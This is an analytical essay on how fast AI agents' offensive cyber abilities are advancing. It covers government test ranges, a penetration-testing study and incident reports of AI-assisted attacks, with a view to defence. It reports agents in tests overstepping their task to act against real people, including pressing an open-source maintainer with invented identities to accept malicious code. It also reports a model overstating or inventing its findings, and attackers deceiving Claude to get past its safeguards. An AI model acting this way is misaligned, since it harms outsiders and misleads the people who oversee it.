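The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests advanced models, has tested successive models on the same simulated network, which makes progress fairly easy to follow. The network, called The Last Ones, imitates that of a small company with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over, using weaknesses that AISI planted. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, but its later posts say 20, so comparisons with human speed are rough.

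That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed per run rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run reached step 22, more than two-thirds of the total, but AISI estimated that a person would need only about six of the 14 hours to get that far.

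Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also took models up to 59% further, with no sign of levelling off, and required no extra skill from the person running the agent. If that holds elsewhere, an attacker can partly replace scarce expertise with money.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best run of any earlier model in the paper. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that the model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of that network.

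AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few runs, Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance.

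An attacker with a 30% chance of success per try has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, as long as nobody notices the failures. AISI noted that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts. A clumsy agent could therefore score as well as a careful one. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

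### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, in consultation with the NCSC. The range, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, which had urged companies in April to remove the routes intruders use, helped to build it. The company keeps separate account systems for its offices, its administrators and its research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection runs automatically. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could get through a network where nobody had deliberately built a way through.

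AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

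A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every attempt had the same target. Zero Energy had at least one gap that the model could reliably find, and nobody knows how many real companies have such a gap.

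A company that tested a network like this one with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, would have seen every attack fail and might have concluded that the network had hard barriers. Four months later, a newer OpenAI model got through every time. Repeated failure by one attacker therefore cannot prove that a control is a barrier, since a better attacker may find it only an obstacle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

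Both Astra models did original research, which AISI had never seen models do in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. In Bianco's pyramid, building a new tool is a heavy burden on an attacker, but in these tests the whole job, tools included, typically cost $168.

The tests also give an idea of how easily agents work in parallel. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. Half the runs took at least the median time and none took less than 5.3 hours, so the 12 runs took at least 124 hours in total and some must have overlapped. To do the same with people, AISI would have needed several expert teams who were free that week.

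### How far to trust the result

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than AISI intended, or than a real network would be. The most important was a setup mistake that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to work their way towards. The models still had no login credentials, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold, so the test provides little evidence about their ability to break in from outside.

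This accidental opening matters less for detection and response, which assumes that an attacker has already got in. It matters more for layered defence, because the models faced one layer fewer than the designers had planned. The mistake is also realistic, because specialists made it despite having five months, a security review and help from a specialist firm. Few companies have taken such care over their own networks.

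AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what the public can do with the versions OpenAI sells. One set of Windows security features was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. This gave the models less to search but also fewer openings, so it is unclear whether it made the attacks easier or harder.

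Having no internet access or human guidance also held the models back. Blocking internet access was a sensible precaution, since Martin reported that models from four companies had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human expert's guidance could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two findings may differ because the testers meant different things by "hardened". A network can follow good practice throughout, as Zero Energy largely did, and still leave a usable path between well-protected machines. AISI says its result supports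 OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The pace of improvement makes testing difficult. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected it to challenge models for some time, but two models solved it on first use. AISI has said that it keeps having to raise its forecasts. Companies that test their defences once a year have the same problem, since the attacker they tested against may be several model generations old by the time they act on the findings.

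### What an attempt costs

At $168 a run, an attacker who succeeded against one company in 20 would have to earn $3,360 from each success to break even. Under Herley's reasoning, that price would make it worthwhile to attack many companies that were once too small to justify a skilled intruder's time. That assumes the attacker has a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

Attackers are most likely to get an agent that can attack a whole network by using open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them privately, so their makers can't monitor users or withdraw a model after it is misused. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older Claude models on The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

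| Model | Access | Cost of one run | How far it got on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | Less far than Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | About $46 | About as far as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

For comparison, a professional tester at $60 an hour would cost about $1,200 for the 20 hours that AISI thinks a person needs to finish the range. None of the four models in the table finished it on average, so the table's prices are for attempts that usually fell short. A hundred runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $119, but they would achieve little if the model always got stuck at the same point.

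AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running an open model can differ. How soon open models will catch up is more uncertain. AISI found them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. It gave the range results less weight than its larger set of short tasks, and warned that the gap did not predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027.

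### Fifteen hours with nobody watching

Zero Energy had software that could block actions automatically, but no SOC, person or AI system to investigate alerts. AISI says the results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network.

The test range has no SOC, and adding one could change the result completely. If a SOC had a one-in-ten chance each hour of noticing the agent and removing it for good, an intrusion lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would succeed only about 1% of the time. One lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would succeed 20% of the time, and one as short as that model's fastest run would succeed 57% of the time. Against a weaker SOC with a one-in-100 chance each hour, the 15.4-hour intrusion would succeed 86% of the time. All these attacks would succeed in the range, so a perfect score there is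 compatible with almost any outcome in a defended company.

Speed also matters in this calculation, even when both models always succeed. The newer model took about a third as long, so a SOC had about a third as many chances to catch it.

Fifteen hours is slow compared with recent intrusions. The fastest quarter of data thefts in Unit 42's cases took at most 72 minutes, and the water utility that CISA tested isolated its first intruders within 20 minutes. On these figures, a good SOC would have had plenty of time to act against the agents in Zero Energy. However, an agent may spend part of its time on analysis that leaves no trace in the target's records, and it would probably finish sooner against an ordinary company's weaker controls.

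A SOC also has to notice the intruder, and the evidence on this is thinnest. Irregular's tests of individual skills include one called evasion, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. On finding and exploiting flaws, Sol scored 85% and Astra 100%. If the evasion score measures what its name suggests, the models have improved more at attacking than at going unnoticed, which would be good news for defenders. But a SOC can't work out from scores on separate exercises how many alerts a whole intrusion would set off, or whether its analysts would read them.

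The NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency denied that the results were "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could get into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. It also thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

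That last judgement is plausible, but nobody tested it in Zero Energy, and defenders can still miss an attack that is detectable in principle. Capita and several of CISA's targets had alerts that nobody acted on in time. The NCSC's reassurance means little for companies like these unless they change how they handle alerts.

The agency's advice is mostly about removing opportunities for attackers. It wants organisations to take anything offline that does not need to be on the internet, put many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or a private network, and patch those systems within hours. It says they should remove old systems that nobody can patch, scan or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already control them. For the rest of the network, it recommends stronger logins, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

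Removing a system from the internet works however many agents are looking for it, while patching within hours works only if the patch is applied before an attacker exploits the flaw. The NCSC also says that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That would include the assessment by managers in CISA's 2024 case, who had accepted the risk of an outdated web server.

AISI has known about the missing defenders since its first results. In April it said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response, and in May that it was adding active defences. Zero Energy included automated protection, which was only part of what AISI had planned. AISI plans a new version that will separately test an attacker outside the network and one with a foothold. That will clear up the effect of the setup error, but it does not by itself add SOC staff to the test.

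### Agents and professionals on a real network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's live computer-science network of about 8,000 machines. The university scanned for flaws every month and required EDR and central logging on its more sensitive systems. The testers and agents worked from the same kind of machine with a student's level of access. The professionals received $2,000 each and could actively work for up to ten hours.

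The researchers built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among any number of sub-agents and a separate component checks each finding before the system submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several supervising models with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The researchers scored participants on the technical difficulty and severity of each valid finding, and counted only the agents' first ten hours of work.

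| Participant | Findings submitted | Share that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a research agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

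The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The version with GPT-5 beat five of them. Three other agent systems found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early.

The study's lowest cost figure is sometimes misleading, because the version that cost about $18 an hour, ARTEMIS with GPT-5, placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, and Lin and colleagues give $60 for a professional, so at 2025 prices a top-ranking agent saved almost nothing on wages. An attacker would have gained more from the agent's availability, since it needs no training or sleep and its owner can start another copy.

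ARTEMIS also followed up several leads at once better than the professionals did. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate, with up to eight sub-agents running at the same time and just under three on average. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used the flaws they found to get further into the network. It also had trouble using graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found.

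ARTEMIS also produced many false findings. With GPT-5, nearly half of its findings were wrong, including failed logins that it reported as successful, while eight of the professionals submitted nothing invalid. A false finding from a hired tester wastes staff time, but for an intruder it is another action on the network that monitoring software might flag. An agent that makes many wrong guesses may therefore do well in an unmonitored test but badly against a SOC that reads its alerts.

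The software around a model made a large difference to its score. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a standard set of separate hacking puzzles, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. ARTEMIS added planning and the ability to keep track of a long job, most of which tests of single skills did not measure. This supports AISI's view that its own results, which come from a particular set-up, are a minimum.

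The professionals' results also show that a large network can have many ways in. All ten found at least one flaw that gave them control of a system or an administrator's powers. Together they found 49 different flaws. Most of them reported the same two, but nearly all the others appeared on only one or two people's lists. A university that hired one tester and fixed everything on that person's list would have left most of the 49 open. That may have been an acceptable risk when few people were looking, but it is much less acceptable when somebody can set dozens of agents to search the same network.

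Lin and colleagues warn that ten people and a few agent runs are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that real tests usually last one to two weeks. The models are also much older than those AISI tested in November 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

This test included defenders, but they did not try to stop the agents. The university's IT staff knew about the test, watched the network, and manually approved actions that its defences had flagged and would otherwise have blocked. A real intruder would have had to get past those defences. The results therefore don't show how many of these findings the agents would have made if the staff had responded as usual. Lin and colleagues list this among the study's main limitations and plan to connect defensive tools such as a SIEM to later tests.

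## Incident reports of attacks run with AI agents

In AISI's ranges and in the university test, nobody tried to stop the agents. Incident reports describe attacks on organisations with their usual staff, alerts and unfinished repairs, so they come closer to showing how well detection and response work. But they are much less precise than tests, because victims disclose little and investigators often have to infer how much of the work the AI did.

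The questions for each case are how many organisations the attacker targeted at once, how the attacker got in, who noticed and how soon, and what stopped the attack.

### Thirty targets and a few supervisors

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored was using its Claude model for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

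Human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve important decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to attacking it and which data to take.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At ten minutes per four-hour job, one person could keep 24 jobs going at once. Anthropic estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the work overall, which implies that each accomplished as much as five to ten people would have without the model. The lower ratio is probably closer to the truth, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details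 that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes in the university test.

The case is good evidence that skilled operators are becoming less scarce, at least for a group that already had some. It is less clear whether exploits are becoming less scarce too. Claude found flaws in the targets by itself and wrote code to exploit them, which used to take a specialist. But the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available testing tools, and Anthropic mentions no zero-days.

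If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers breached about one target in seven. Anthropic does not explain why the other attacks failed, which would be the most useful thing for defenders to know about the case. The targets' defences may have worked, Claude may have made mistakes, or the bans on the group's accounts may have come in time.

Anthropic also predicted that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. A case from early 2026 shows how far one such attacker got.

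### One small group and 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. Amazon Web Services judged in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that the attacker was one person or a small group, motivated by money and with low to medium skills. The attacker used AI services from at least two companies to plan attacks, write tools and get suggestions for what to do next.

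The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login factor. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

The figure of 600 probably overstates what AI contributed. Software has long been able to try common passwords on large numbers of devices, and some victims owned several of the firewalls. AI may have mattered more once the attacker was inside. The attacker took over the Windows account systems of multiple organisations and went after their backups, a common preparation for ransomware. Amazon believes work on this scale would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

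The attacker rarely got past a competent defence. According to the attacker's own notes, attempts failed because services were patched or the necessary connections were closed, and one victim's key systems were well protected. The attacker then moved on to easier targets. This fits Herley's model, in which a profit-seeking attacker skips hard targets when weak ones are plentiful. These failures are less reassuring about future attacks, because Amazon also found that the attacker could not adapt when a plan failed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which repaired its own tools in AISI's tests, might not have given up.

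### A free tool and a busy autumn

In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test an organisation's security. It was meant for authorised tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that hostile groups had started using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and modified versions continued to spread.

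ARTEX's users choose which AI model to connect to it, and the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, got less far in AISI's 32-step range than an older Claude model, so the attackers' models were probably well behind the best. Even so, attackers in one campaign stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

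In another attack, they compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells IT-management software, and gained a way into the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Microsoft attributed the attack to groups backed by the Chinese state. A single compromised supplier could expose thousands of customers long before AI agents existed, so the 2,250 figure doesn't measure how many attacks agents can run in parallel.

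Greig also reports Amazon's finding that some groups stole access to AI models and used it to pay for the search for more stolen access. An attacker like this pays almost nothing per attempt, and Herley expected every weakness to matter when attempts are that cheap.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Wiz linked, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried several ways into many organisations at the same time. At one of them, the operator used stolen login details to reach the victim's private code and then its cloud systems. Wiz was tracking about a dozen campaigns of this kind.

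The best-known victim that autumn was the European Commission, where the first signs of an attack appeared on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. A spokesperson called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The name ARTEX came from POLITICO, which reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer-emergency team, had identified it. How the attackers got in is not public.

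### Attacks that nobody ordered

Some agents attacked real people and systems without an attacker telling them to. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in July 2026 in which seven models worked on security challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

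Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so these rates would not reliably predict the results of other tests.

AISI stresses that the agents did not break out of their secure environment. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, as was normal in its tests. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

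Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authorised tasks inside research organisations, as well as from people who misuse public models.

These cases are small, but they don't fit the economic explanation of why most weak targets escape attack. A thief who has to earn back the cost of an attempt will leave an open-source maintainer with nothing worth stealing alone, but an agent trying to complete a test has no such reason to do so.

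### Ordinary weaknesses, more labour

On 24 November 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an overview of recent attacks with what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These are tools such as ARTEX that people built for testing security and attackers now use. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise lack, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers gained speed, thoroughness, quick learning from failure and low cost. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold for later use, Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

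Most of the individual cases involved basic methods of entry. The FortiGate attacker used weak passwords, the campaign that Wiz tracked used stolen login details, and most of the models that reached real systems during tests also did so by basic means. *JADEPUFFER*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a ransomware operation run with AI that began with an exposed system for which a patch was already available. The 2025 espionage campaign is a partial exception, since Claude found flaws that the operators had not pointed out.

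So far, agents have mainly made attackers' labour plentiful. Patching within 24 hours would have closed JADEPUFFER's way in, but it would not have protected the 600 firewalls, whose owners needed better passwords and a second login factor. The NCSC says that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Many organisations lacked that practice because they could get away without it. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. The FBI says that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and employee applications. Florêncio and Herley argued that rare weaknesses went unexploited because looking for them cost more than they were worth. These are the first large cases in which companies seem to have lost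 that protection.

### Who noticed first

The number of targets tells us little about how well the victims defended themselves. For that, it matters who discovered the attack.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it had been going on | What was done about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, the model's developer | Not public | Anthropic banned accounts and warned victims over ten days |
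| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Amazon, which was not a victim | Up to 39 days | Amazon shared what it knew; strong defences had already turned the attacker away |
| European Commission, 2026 | Not public | Not public | The Commission took several services offline |
| AISI's test agents, 2026 | AISI's own security team | Up to three days | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

In both of the large campaigns, the public learned of the attack from an outsider, not a victim. Some victims may have noticed and said nothing, but the outsider also had a better view. In the 2025 campaign, each of the 30 targets could see only its own share of the attack, while Anthropic could see all of it. Running many intrusions at once makes an attacker easier to notice for the company whose model the attacker uses, but not for any one victim.

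That advantage may not last. Anthropic was able to ban the group because the group used a model running on Anthropic's computers. The NCSC says attackers now combine the testing tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A developer cannot see how an attacker uses a model on a private machine, and an attacker using stolen access looks like the customer it was stolen from. Even in 2025, Anthropic discovered the group only after several break-ins had succeeded.

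Amazon made its discovery only because the attacker had carelessly left attack plans, victims' details and the tools' code on a server that anyone could reach. McCarthy and Ramati see the same carelessness among ARTEX users, and the FBI cites a count of over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. Defenders can't count on professional groups making the same mistakes.

AISI responded the fastest of the four. Its monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, and staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. However, the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had built nothing to watch the tests as they ran. AISI also had an easier job than most victims because the agents were running on its own machines, so it could switch them off.

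Organisations that rely on outsiders to warn them can also wait a long time. The FortiGate campaign ran for 39 days, so an organisation whose firewall was compromised in the first week could have had an intruder for a month before anyone warned it.

The Commission's own response may have caused part of the disruption. The Commission said it took services offline as a protective measure, and its spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. The shutdown may have prevented a theft, or the attackers may never have been after the data. Either way, staff went more than ten days without normal payroll and leave systems, the kind of disruption the NCSC had in mind when it urged caution about automated responses that affect many systems.

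### Noisy attackers

According to the NCSC's overview, these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and other reports support this. McCarthy and Ramati call the attacks "far from stealthy" and say that Wiz's behaviour-based rules caught the campaign they tracked, whichever tool the attacker used. In some of the intrusions the FBI examined, security software on the machines blocked attempts to move to the servers that control Windows accounts.

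But noise helps only if someone reacts to it in time. The FBI says that ARTEX sets off alerts but leaves defenders little time, with some intrusions going from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Human attackers can move as quickly, as the 2025 figures from Sophos and Unit 42 showed. The water utility that CISA tested would have reacted to such an intrusion with time to spare, but Capita would have reacted too late.

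A noisy attacker also creates work for defenders. The agents in Wiz's cases tried every way in they could find, and each failed attempt may raise an alert that an analyst has to dismiss.

Amazon executives are less reassuring, saying that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). The two views are compatible if the traces come mostly from the search for a way in, because an intruder who then logs in with a stolen account may look much like a member of staff.

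Some of the traces are also easy to remove. ARTEX sometimes puts its own name on files and requests, and the FBI lists this among the signs to look for. The name belongs near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, since an attacker can change it in moments. Internet addresses are also weak evidence. The FBI's second notice, in December, listed 102 addresses and advised organisations to check each before blocking it, because cloud providers reassign them (Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The attacker in Wiz's case used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Shared address lists were never strong protection and would have been close to useless against this attacker.

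The NCSC warns that the noise may not last if future tools prioritise stealth. The present tools are probably noisy because they were designed for authorised tests, where setting off alarms doesn't matter. Developers who build tools for criminals will care more about avoiding detection. AISI's ranges don't penalise agents for triggering alerts, so they give little indication of how soon quieter agents will arrive.

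Constantin reports that, because time is short, the FBI wants software to take the first steps without waiting for approval, such as cancelling stolen logins and cutting off affected machines, and staff to check the result later. This goes further than Chismon, who wants a person to weigh each defensive action, though the two positions differ less over a single laptop than over a payroll system.

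### Have attacks risen?

Earlier in 2026 the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate roughly unchanged since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. CrowdStrike's count of intrusions, nearly flat to June, is consistent with this. Two months after Martin wrote, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

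These statements can all be true. ARTEX appeared only in July, and an attack that began in September would rarely have been public by 22 September. The European Commission took four weeks from the first signs to confirm that it had been attacked.

Martin's September remark and the NCSC's November remark may also describe different quantities, since the first concerned attacks of every kind and the second concerned attacks that used AI. If attackers carry out 100 attacks a month and the number using AI rises from five to 40, AI-assisted attacks have increased eightfold, but defenders face no more intrusions than before. Showing that intrusions are becoming less scarce requires a count of all intrusions, whether or not they used AI.

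The closest thing to such a count comes from incident-response companies. McCarthy and Ramati say that requests to Wiz's incident-response team had tripled, in line with what they describe as overwhelming demand across the industry. Companies ask for help whether or not the intruder used AI, so this is better evidence of a real rise than a list of AI cases. But the figure comes from one supplier and is given without an absolute number, and alarming headlines may have prompted some requests that turned out to be nothing.

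If the tripling is typical, it matters even for companies that have had only one intrusion, because many of them depend on outside investigators who serve many clients. An investigation firm that was busy a third of the time would be fully occupied after demand tripled, and one that was busier would have a growing queue. A company with a single intrusion could therefore have to wait while its investigators work on intrusions at other clients.

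McCarthy and Ramati count 20 more incidents that suppliers disclosed in about three weeks, after nine that Wiz had linked at the end of October. This is weaker evidence because investigators had by then learned what ARTEX looked like and were searching for it. Some of the 20 may be attacks they would previously have attributed to people.

The number of ARTEX control panels has grown too. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press reports, cites a count of 8,427 panels visible from the internet at some point between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program. Researchers and authorised testers run some of the panels, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers, but it does show that withdrawing the free tool did not make it scarce.

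Google's Threat Intelligence Group announced on 16 November, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), that AI-run attacks had crossed a "significant threshold". In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift to largely automated attacks. These warnings are not independent of one another, because Wiz works with the Google team and the FBI's November alert drew on research that security companies had already published. Several of the announcements may rest on the same few dozen cases.

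### Which attacks become public

Every attack discussed here became public because somebody caught it, so agents that got in quietly and left, or are still inside, are missing. This could partly explain the finding that attackers use only familiar weaknesses. An attack through an unknown flaw is harder to notice and to explain afterwards, so it is less likely to end up in a government overview. The impression that AI attackers are noisy has the same problem, since noise is one of the reasons investigators found them.

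Failed attacks are missing as well. AWS's account is valuable because the attacker's notes recorded the failures, but few attackers leave their notes where investigators can read them. An organisation whose playbook isolated the first machine in two minutes has little reason to report the attack, and its staff may not have known that an agent was behind it.

Attribution to AI is often partial. Amazon recognised AI-written tools from the style of the code and confirmed it with the attacker's plans. Investigators at a victim usually have only the logs, where very rapid requests suggest an agent but could also come from ordinary automation. McCarthy and Ramati warn against reading activity labelled ARTEX as one campaign, because it comes from many unrelated operators. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI's December notice, people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

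The organisations that publish these cases have their own interests. Amazon and Wiz sell security services. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used, and concluded from the episode that defenders should adopt AI too. Reporting the misuse of its own product was unlikely to be good advertising, however. Governments want organisations to fix their basic weaknesses, so they have reason to choose examples where doing so would have helped. The FBI named no victims in December and gave no count of incidents.

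Even a complete record of the attacks would not show how much difference the agents made. A company with a weak firewall password in January 2026 might have lost its data in March to a criminal working without agents. AWS and Anthropic both say that the attackers they described did the work of larger teams. This claim is plausible, but it rests on a comparison with hypothetical attacks. It would be much stronger if investigators recorded how many intrusions each attacker ran at once before and after starting to use agents.
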